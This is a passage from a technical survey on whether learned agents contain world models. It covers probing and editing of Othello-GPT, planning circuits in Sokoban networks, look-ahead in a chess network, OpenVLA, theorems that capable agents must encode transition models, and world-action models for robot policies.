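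Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A small neural network probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained transformer. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes work for predicting whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. If the network represents that player's discs as +1 and the opponent's as −1, then +1 means black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so a linear probe, which has fixed weights, can't get the colour from this number alone.

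Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses this board by editing the board inside the network. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 if the edit had changed nothing. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network wasn't matching boards to positions it had seen. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

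This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the current state, but not that it has a transition function. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game by its starting board and two rules. A validation rule takes a board and gives the legal moves, while an update rule takes a board and a move and gives the next board. The edits show that Othello-GPT applies something like the validation rule to its internal board. It may also have something like the update rule, since *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts evidence that it represents which discs each move flips. But those moves are already in its input, whereas an agent comparing two options must predict the board after a move that hasn't been played. Othello-GPT learned from random moves, so it has no use for working out which legal move is better.

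### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better test because acting well requires looking ahead. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without any component built to predict the next state. The network runs through its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the grid.

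Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They guessed that this network would store its plan square by square. For each square, one linear probe predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and another the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe can also predict that this will never happen. Although each probe uses only the 32 numbers at its own square, it does far better than a probe on the raw board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from the boxes to the targets, with an occasional gap.

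The routes also improve with time. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the maps predicted the player's later moves increasingly well. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some levels the network replaced a short but blocked route with a longer one. These replacements are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are individual examples, so this part of the case is weaker than the rest.

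For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to a square at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
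|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit marks only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. Random vectors also succeeded fairly often in most conditions, with large differences between vectors. Any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the player the other way. The most convincing result is for boxes at layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

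A map of future moves could still just predict the agent's own habits, without modeling what the moves do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, addressed this by examining the weights of a similar Sokoban network. They call each of the 32 numbers, taken across the whole grid, a channel. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, high activation on a square marks a future move of the player or a box from there, so the moves can be read without a probe. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

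The weights that connect these channels build the plan. When the channel for "push right" is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right. In effect, they store the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Suppose a row has a box on square 1 and a wall on square 4. The activation spreads from square 1 to squares 2 and 3, but the wall produces a negative value. A second set of weights, which normally extends routes backward from the targets, carries this negative value back towards the box and erases the route. If two directions are active on the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

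Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. This seems fair, because the weights give the result of a push that the player hasn't made and may never make. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 let the network, which was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solve a 40 × 40 level. But the model covers only obstacles and steps of one square, and there is no sign that the network predicts whole future boards.

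The architecture also helped, because the network's activations are laid out like the board and the same weights apply at every square, which makes "one square to the right" easy to store. A VLA's residual stream has no such built-in layout of the places its arm could reach. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

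### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found a related ability in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with an explicit search. They removed the search and studied the network, a transformer that treats each square as a token. They changed a position slightly so that the best move was different, then patched activations from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player would land one move after the immediate move had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential other square lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55.

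Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that this network solves and a weaker network doesn't, so their result shows that look-ahead occurs but doesn't show how often. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the current position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

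Some researchers change the agent's input instead of its activations. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe and recorded how much future reward the agent expected. In 95.6% of cases, it expected the most reward when both were present, compared with 25% if the four combinations were ranked at random. The agent has learned that the diamond is worth little without the pickaxe. But it could have learned that the combination precedes a reward without predicting anything that happens in between.

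### Does OpenVLA predict what its actions will do?

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for a transition function in a robot policy. OpenVLA learned to act by imitating demonstrations. Finding the current scene in its activations would prove little, because the policy receives a picture of that scene, so they tried to predict how the scene would change. Let e_t be the average of the image-patch vectors that enter the language model at step t. The target is

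Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t,

where K is the number of steps ahead. If the average is (2.0, 1.0) now and (2.3, 0.9) three steps later, the target for K = 3 is (0.3, −0.1). Without the subtraction, a probe could score well just by copying the current picture, since successive pictures are nearly the same.

The probes were trained on activations from four layers, using 400 LIBERO episodes. The table gives the best probe's test R². That probe often received the current image vectors as well as the activations.

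| Steps ahead | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Molinari and colleagues trained baseline probes on the current image vectors alone. These did worse in every suite and at every distance, and most of the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed little advantage over this baseline. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

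The baseline shows that the activations contain information about the coming change that a simple probe can't get from the averaged picture. But part of this information is probably the next action, which OpenVLA is trained to output and which Buurmeijer and colleagues could partly read from its activations. Suppose the gripper is at position x and the next action moves it by a. The change is then exactly a, so if the activation contains a, a linear probe can predict the change perfectly even if the network never computes the gripper's final position, x + a. A fairer baseline would give the probe both the current picture and the action.

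The action alone can't explain the high scores at 30 steps, because OpenVLA outputs only one action at a time. We would also expect a transition function to score lower at longer distances, because its errors usually grow, as they did in MuZero. Molinari and colleagues attribute the increase to noise, which dominates the change over a single step. Another possible reason is that the tasks follow a routine. In LIBERO, an arm that has just grasped the soup will nearly always be near the basket some time later, and a probe that recognises the stage of the task can predict this. The analysis assumes a fixed way of acting, so it doesn't show what OpenVLA would predict if the arm did something unusual in the same scene.

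Molinari and colleagues did not edit any activations, which they say averaging over patches prevented. Their results therefore fit a network that represents its next action and the usual course of the task at least as well as they fit one that models the consequences of its actions. OpenVLA reads its own action tokens as it produces them, so researchers could force different actions in the same scene and check whether later activations predict each outcome. Any difference would have to come from the action, but the probe would still need to be compared with a baseline that also receives the action.

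### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A network may predict very well without having learned the rules behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by fine-tuning a network on many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state, then checking how it generalises. They call this method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations.

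One test, for example, gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1. Two different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that generalises by board should give both the same label, but should not systematically give different boards the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first criterion and 0.62 on the second. A transformer without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

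Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tend to group together boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but the legal moves right. Li and colleagues also scored their edits by legal moves, so this finding and the Othello-GPT result conflict less than they seem to. Also, if errors were independent, an error rate of 1.7% per square would leave only 0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 33% of boards entirely correct. Othello-GPT may represent the board well enough for its task, but not in a form that fine-tuning can easily use.

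In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, where it learned to predict each planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that received the true masses and positions.

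The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer because its training data contain very little information about the size of the force. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. However, this doesn't explain why the predictions failed to follow even the simple dependence on distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the transformer receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn that they are close together. In the published model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and this imprecision makes it hard to compute distances accurately.

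Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, with noise added to keep errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The first network seems to fit a curve to the whole path, as Kepler did, while the second uses something closer to Newton's law.

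The result for two positions is partly built into the task. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

If a planet moves from 10.0 to 10.9 along one axis and gravity contributes −0.1, its next position is 2 × 10.9 − 10.0 − 0.1 = 11.7. The acceleration is a linear combination of the two inputs and the correct output. A probe could therefore recover the acceleration's components from any network that keeps the inputs and predicts well, even if the network never computes force as a separate step. Liu and colleagues used such probes instead of the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would adapt better to new tasks.

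Their results show that a network can fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned another accurate description of the same orbits. The networks given 100 positions also predicted more accurately than those given two, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse. A network could fit the training data without representing the force, and a policy could likewise reproduce LIBERO's demonstrations without being able to predict what would happen if it pushed the soup off the table.

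## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The experiments on Othello-GPT, the Sokoban networks and OpenVLA examined particular networks, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues covers every agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, however it learned to achieve them. Knowing what such an agent would do is enough to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. In this sense, the agent's policy contains a world model.

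People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. But Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem is just a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

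### The setting

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent always observes the exact state, and its policy is deterministic, so the agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

A sub-goal requires a state or action from a given set to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. "Eventually hold the soup, then eventually release it over the basket" has depth 2. Goals can also be joined with "or". In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot looks for the engineer if the repair is likely to fail, so its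 choice is evidence of how likely the repair is to succeed.

The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

its chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance.

If the best possible policy would succeed 60% of the time, δ = 0.5 requires a success rate of at least 30%.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a gripper is closed around a can, and lifting works with probability P = 0.7 because the can sometimes slips. The agent has to attempt the lift ten times, returning to the starting state after each attempt. Its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that at most k of the ten lifts work or that more than k do.

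There is no time limit, and the agent can always return to the starting state. A perfect agent's chance of success therefore depends only on the lifts and comes from the binomial distribution.

| k | At most k lifts work | More than k lifts work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

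A perfect agent switches its choice at k = 7, and 7/10 is the probability we wanted. In general, the switch happens at the median number of successes, which is within one of the mean, 10P.

An agent with δ = 0.5 can pick the worse option if that option's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore choose "at most k" at k = 6 or "more than k" at k = 7, but it must pick the better option at k = 5 and k = 8. Its first switch to "at most k" must then come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

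Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. The method needs no rollouts because it uses only the agent's first action for each goal, though checking that the agent has a low failure rate would take a great many rollouts.

### The error bound

With m attempts, the number of successes has mean mP and standard deviation √(mP(1 − P)). Suppose the value of k at which the agent switches, k*, is t standard deviations above the mean. The limit on the failure rate implies that the probability of k* or more successes is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, this probability is also at most 1/(1 + t²), so t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The same argument applies if k* is below the mean.

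Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more, so n = 2m + 1. Dividing the distance between k* and the mean by m gives

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Goals of depth 101 allow 50 attempts. If P is 0.5, the error at this depth is at most 0.07 when δ = 0 and 0.10 when δ = 0.5. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. When δ = 0.9, the error is still at most 0.10 if the agent can handle goals of depth 501.

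For rare outcomes, however, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0, the bound is 0.014. An event with a 1% probability has a 61% chance of never happening in 50 attempts, so a perfect agent chooses "at most k" for every k from 0 up, as it would if the event were impossible. If a cup shatters in 1% of grasps, a policy can be perfect on these goals without having learned that cups shatter, though longer goals would require it to learn this.

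### Immediate outcomes and single tasks

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. Suppose the goal is to have the can in the air at the next step, and lifting achieves this with probability 0.7 and pushing with probability 0.1. A perfect agent lifts, and it would still lift if lifting succeeded with probability only 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent can't be used to bound any single transition probability. Their proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, so any record of choices is consistent with such an environment, whatever its probabilities are.

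The choices still show that no action is better than the chosen one. In the ten-lift test, the agent also only ranks two options, but each option's odds depend on P in a known way, so a series of rankings measures P.

A single long-term task reveals little as well. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns from seeing the optimal policy for one reward function, if all possible environments were equally likely beforehand. The answer is exactly

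number of states × log₂(number of actions) bits.

With 20 states and 5 actions, specifying one action for each state takes about 46 bits, while the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities. This result covers agents that maximise reward over many steps, so planning far ahead doesn't require a detailed world model unless the goals are also varied.

### Agents that break the assumptions

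Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using slightly simpler goals than those in the proof. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked fairly well because the agents with more experience did well on average. With goals up to depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

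Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the second figure only to 0.031. The remaining error probably comes mostly from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries has a standard error of 0.04.

The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit world model, which the extraction algorithm could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent that has one, but it does not test whether agents trained only to act form such a model.

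*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that do well only on average. The bound on the average error includes a term that is at least as large as the average failure rate and doesn't shrink with greater depth. With an average failure rate of 4%, the bound can't fall below 0.04, however many attempts the goals involve. Such a term is expected because an agent could concentrate its failures on a few transitions and know nothing about them.

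### Random choices and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extraction now looks for the value of k at which the agent's preferred option changes. This works only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent can reach δ = 0.5 on all these goals by tossing a coin, without knowing anything about P. The two options' chances of success add up to 1, so a coin toss succeeds half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance.

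With m attempts, the new bound is

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the bound is 0.11 when δ = 0 and 0.18 when δ = 0.4. For a deterministic agent, the bounds are 0.07 and 0.09.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent has to master. Richens and colleagues use a logic in which "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" is a list of about 600 trillion sequences joined by "or". Cifuentes shows that for deterministic agents, goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the agent could choose between getting one success and getting several failures in a row. If the probability of success, P, is 0.3, then the probability of three failures in a row is 0.343 and the probability of four is 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices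 alone place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

### When the agent can't see everything

The assumption of full observation is a serious limitation for robots, because a camera doesn't show what is inside a closed drawer. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies also holds when the agent observes the state only partially or not at all. The proof relies on the lack of a time limit, which lets an agent that moves at random eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as the goal requires. A blind robot can therefore do as well as one with perfect vision, and it needs to know P only for its first choice.

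Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. Because the goals refer to the true state, the robot could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing P.

Nayebi's results on partial observation are closer to a robot's actual situation. Suppose a robot has put the soup in one of two drawers and closed both, so the picture is the same in either case. It must bet on whether opening the left drawer will reveal the soup. The probability is 0.9 if it used the left drawer and 0.1 if it used the right one. A policy whose memory is the same in both cases must make the same bet in both, so it wins 50% of the time on average when 90% is possible, a failure rate of 44% relative to the best possible policy. A policy with a much lower failure rate must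 therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

Such a bet shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. To estimate the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. If it prefers the bet on the drawer to a lottery with an 85% chance of winning but not to one with a 95% chance, the probability is roughly between these values. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. Nayebi stresses that the requirement depends on the tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

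### Closer to robots

A robot arm moves through a continuous space, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, deal with some continuous environments by using an agent's Q-values instead of its choices. A Q-value is the total future reward that the agent estimates for a goal after taking a given action in a given state. If the estimates are exact, they satisfy the Bellman equation:

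Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (value of arriving in s′).

Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the environment to find the Q-values. Letcher and colleagues keep the Q-values fixed and search for the transition probabilities that fit them. Suppose an action can lead to state A, B or C. For one goal, these states are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the action's Q-value is 5. The action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A half the time and C half the time. For a second goal, the states are worth 0, 10 and 0, and the action's Q-value is 0. This rules out B, so the action must lead to A and C equally often.

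They tested this on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, with an agent trained to bring its fingertip to four positions. The agent's Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal on new goals, including reaching a joint velocity, even though the agent had been trained only to reach positions.

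Four goals are too few for the theorems to guarantee a unique model. The extraction fits a new network to the Q-values, and some of the accuracy could come from that network's tendency to learn smooth functions. However, agents that performed better tended to yield more accurate extracted models (the rank correlation between performance and model error was −0.98), so much of the information seems to come from the agent.

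In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained on positions with one trained on velocities. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But the same procedure was used to extract both models, so it may have introduced the shared error.

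The method doesn't apply to agents without Q-values, which excludes policies like OpenVLA and π0 that learned by imitating demonstrations.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) adapt the theorem to the actions that a robot can successfully carry out in a given state. A robot can pick up a block that is within reach and has nothing on top of it, but not one across the room. An agent that is competent with the feasible actions must encode a model of them, but it needn't model the others.

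This version of the theorem allows the agent to do badly on a small share of tasks, provided that its failures on different tasks are independent. But robot failures often share a cause, such as π0.5's tendency to reach for where an object used to be. The study's experiments don't test the theorem, because they use a language model to predict the results of moving simulated blocks instead of extracting a world model from a policy.

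### What this means for looking inside a network

These theorems concern the information in an agent's behaviour. Suppose a policy has memorised a table with the right choice for every value of k in the ten-lift test. The table switches at 7, so by the theorem's standard the policy contains a model of lifting. But the policy has no variable for "the chance that the can slips", and changing one entry in the table leaves the others unchanged.

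The network produces the behaviour, so it must contain the information somewhere. The theorem doesn't show which layer holds it or whether a linear probe could read it. The information doesn't have to be in the activations all at once, either, because the extraction combines answers to many different goals and the network only has to compute one answer at a time. While a robot follows an instruction to pick up the soup, its activations may contain nothing about what would happen if it pushed the ketchup. Richens and colleagues also say that their result doesn't show that an agent uses the model for planning. The evidence for planning in Sokoban came from editing activations and examining weights, and the theorem can't replace those methods.

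Extraction from behaviour can also miss knowledge that a probe would find. An agent may represent the effects of its actions accurately but plan badly, so its choices don't accurately reflect what it has learned. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant in which δ measures how well the agent does, judged by its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

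The recovered model lists transition probabilities but need not include the laws behind them. A network could therefore satisfy the theorem and still fail Vafa and colleagues' test for Newton's law. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that agents must learn a causal model, but their theorem applies only to agents that adapt to changes in the environment itself.

Extraction would also be impractical for a realistic scene. The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts, finding the switch point for each transition takes about six questions. A table with 20 objects, each in one of ten places, already has 10²⁰ states.

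Today's robot policies are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. They would have to follow instructions such as "lift the can at most seven times out of ten", but π0.5 usually carries out a task even when told not to. If a policy always fails at one of the required goals, δ is 1 and the original bound guarantees nothing. The goals in LIBERO are also very shallow. Putting two moka pots on a stove has depth 2, while the extraction needs a depth of at least 3 for a single attempt. At that depth, the error bound for P = 0.5 is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, which is no better than answering 0.5 every time. So even if a policy completed every LIBERO task, the theorem would not imply that it had learned what any of its actions do.

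## Does learning to predict the future change what a robot policy represents?

The theorems don't imply that today's robot policies contain a world model, but developers can train a policy to predict the future directly, as they do with world-action models (WAMs). It is less clear whether this training changes how a policy represents a scene, or whether the predicted future influences the arm's movements.

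### Three designs

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) distinguishes three WAM designs. A joint WAM, such as Cosmos Policy, generates future images and actions together. A sequential WAM, such as LingBot-VA, predicts the future first and then infers which actions would bring it about. In the soup task, it would generate a video of the can moving into the basket, then infer the gripper movements. An auxiliary WAM, such as FastWAM, predicts the future only as an extra task during training and outputs only actions at run time. VLA-JEPA is also an auxiliary WAM. Like V-JEPA 2, it predicts vectors for future frames rather than pixels, and Kadam and Parsa point out that the part of the model that makes the prediction never receives those frames as input.

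A sequential WAM splits its task into two factors:

p(future, action | now) = p(future | now) × p(action | now, future).

Suppose the demonstrators went left around a bottle 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. A VLA and a sequential WAM that both fit these data perfectly will each go left 60% of the time, but the WAM predicts the route before moving. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) examines whether a WAM trained only on demonstrations is more capable than a VLA or just factorises the same behaviour differently. With limited demonstrations, learning to predict video could still help a policy find better features.

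### Similar success, different movements

Mai and colleagues compared four WAMs and three VLAs on LIBERO. In the table, "acceleration" is the average size of a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}, where a_t is the action at step t, so lower values mean smoother movement. "Progress" is how much closer to its goal the target object ended up, and the last column is the average distance other objects travelled.

| Model | Type | Success | Acceleration | Progress | Path of other objects |
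|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Joint WAM | 98.0% | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| LingBot-VA (long tasks only) | Sequential WAM | 98.0% | 0.093 | 0.199 | 0.174 |
| FastWAM | Auxiliary WAM | 95.3% | 0.098 | 0.127 | 0.673 |
| VLA-JEPA | Auxiliary WAM | 97.1% | 0.117 | 0.162 | 0.036 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 96.6% | 0.124 | 0.128 | 0.687 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 95.8% | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.736 |
| π0 | VLA | 66.9% | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.814 |

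All four WAMs moved more smoothly than the VLAs. Mai and colleagues also conclude that WAMs generally move the target more effectively and disturb other objects less, but this doesn't hold for every WAM. FastWAM made no more progress than π0.5 and disturbed other objects about as much. VLA-JEPA moved the target along a less direct path than π0.5. LingBot-VA's figures come from different tasks, and the π0 checkpoint was much weaker than the versions that score above 90% on LIBERO.

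The object measurements also seem to miss many grasps and placements. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98% of episodes, but the measurements show it grasping the target in only 52.5% and placing it correctly in 41.8%. The seven models also differ in size, backbone and training data, so we can't attribute the differences in their results to prediction alone.

On RoboTwin 2.0, a harder simulated benchmark with two arms, LingBot-VA succeeded in 81.6% of episodes, FastWAM in 67.3% and π0.5 in 44.3%. Smoothness is a misleading measure here because π0.5 barely moved in 95% of its failed episodes. LingBot-VA moved other objects about ten times as far as π0.5 did, perhaps partly because π0.5 often stalled. WAMs were also slower at producing chunks. On LIBERO, π0.5 typically took 0.1 seconds per chunk, Cosmos Policy about 1 second and LingBot-VA 4.7 seconds.

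### Memorised, reactive and predictive features

Mai and colleagues compared the policies by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each one's internal representations and sorting the features into three types. Memorised features respond only to particular episodes or scenes, as in the earlier work on VLAs. Reactive features respond to what is happening now, such as a grasp, across many episodes. Predictive features carry information about what will happen later.

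The sorting uses the four statistics that Swann and colleagues introduced, plus three new ones. The first new statistic measures how long a feature tends to stay active, and the second measures how well it predicts upcoming actions. The third, the future consistency score, is based on the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the network's activation at each of the next few time steps, computed at every moment when the feature is active.

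The study describes two ways to combine these similarities. The method in the main text takes the highest similarity among the later steps for each moment, then averages over moments. The method in the appendix averages over all the later steps, with more weight on moments when the feature is strongly active. For a single moment with similarities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0 over three later steps, the first method gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.2.

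A feature can score high without predicting the future. For example, a feature that represents the table would match later activations because the table is still there. In a check on FastWAM, features of the imagined future scored well above random directions and shuffled episodes. But reversing time hardly lowered their score, as we would expect if the features described things that don't change.

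A classifier trained on 222 hand-labelled features then sorted all the features. It agreed with 90.5% of the hand labels in cross-validation, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right. The labellers had seen the same seven statistics that the classifier receives, so it may largely have learned the rule they used. Only about 18 of the labelled features were predictive, and none of those came from a VLA. The researchers also left out 51 features with suggestive but insufficient evidence of prediction, so the accuracy figure applies only to the clearer cases.

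The classifier labelled 53.2% of the features in LingBot-VA's imagined future as predictive, compared with 5.9% for Cosmos Policy and 7.3% for FastWAM. In the VLAs, which have no imagined future to examine, the share was at most 1.2%. However, LingBot-VA's average future consistency was −0.006, lower than π0.5's 0.011. The classifier also counts long periods of activity as evidence of prediction, and LingBot-VA's features were active for long periods in nearly every episode, which may explain much of the 53.2%. The persistence statistic should be a probability, but its reported average is 23 for FastWAM and 28 for X-VLA.

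Mai and colleagues describe the link between features and behaviour as an association. Statistics on predictive features in the imagined future helped a probe predict which episodes would succeed, raising the AUROC by 0.06. The same kind of statistics from the current image lowered it by 0.03.

### Which models separate a disturbance

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, intervened on activations. They studied three disturbances that make world action models fail: a turned camera, a different starting position for the gripper, and random noise in the image. For the camera and gripper changes, they tested whether a flat boundary separates activations in successful runs from those in failed runs. For noise, they tested whether one separates activations on clean inputs from those on noisy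 inputs.

An activation has many more dimensions than there were samples, so a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups. Hong and colleagues therefore kept only the three main directions along which the paired activations differed. They fitted a plane in this space and scored it by the hinge loss, the average of

max(0, 1 − y × score),

where y is +1 for good runs and −1 for bad ones, and the score's sign shows which side of the plane the activation is on. A good run with a score of 2 adds no loss, one with 0.4 adds 0.6, and one on the wrong side with −1 adds 2.

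Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT, a WAM with separate video and action networks, clearly separated the disturbances on many tasks, but LingBot-VA hardly separated them. DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA both infer actions from a predicted future, so the order of predicting the future and choosing actions can't explain why their results differ.

### Steering with feedback

Ordinary steering, the simplest way to use this structure, adds the average difference between good and bad activations at a fixed strength. Hong and colleagues propose a feedback controller, the world-action linear quadratic regulator (WA-LQR), which measures the activation before correcting it.

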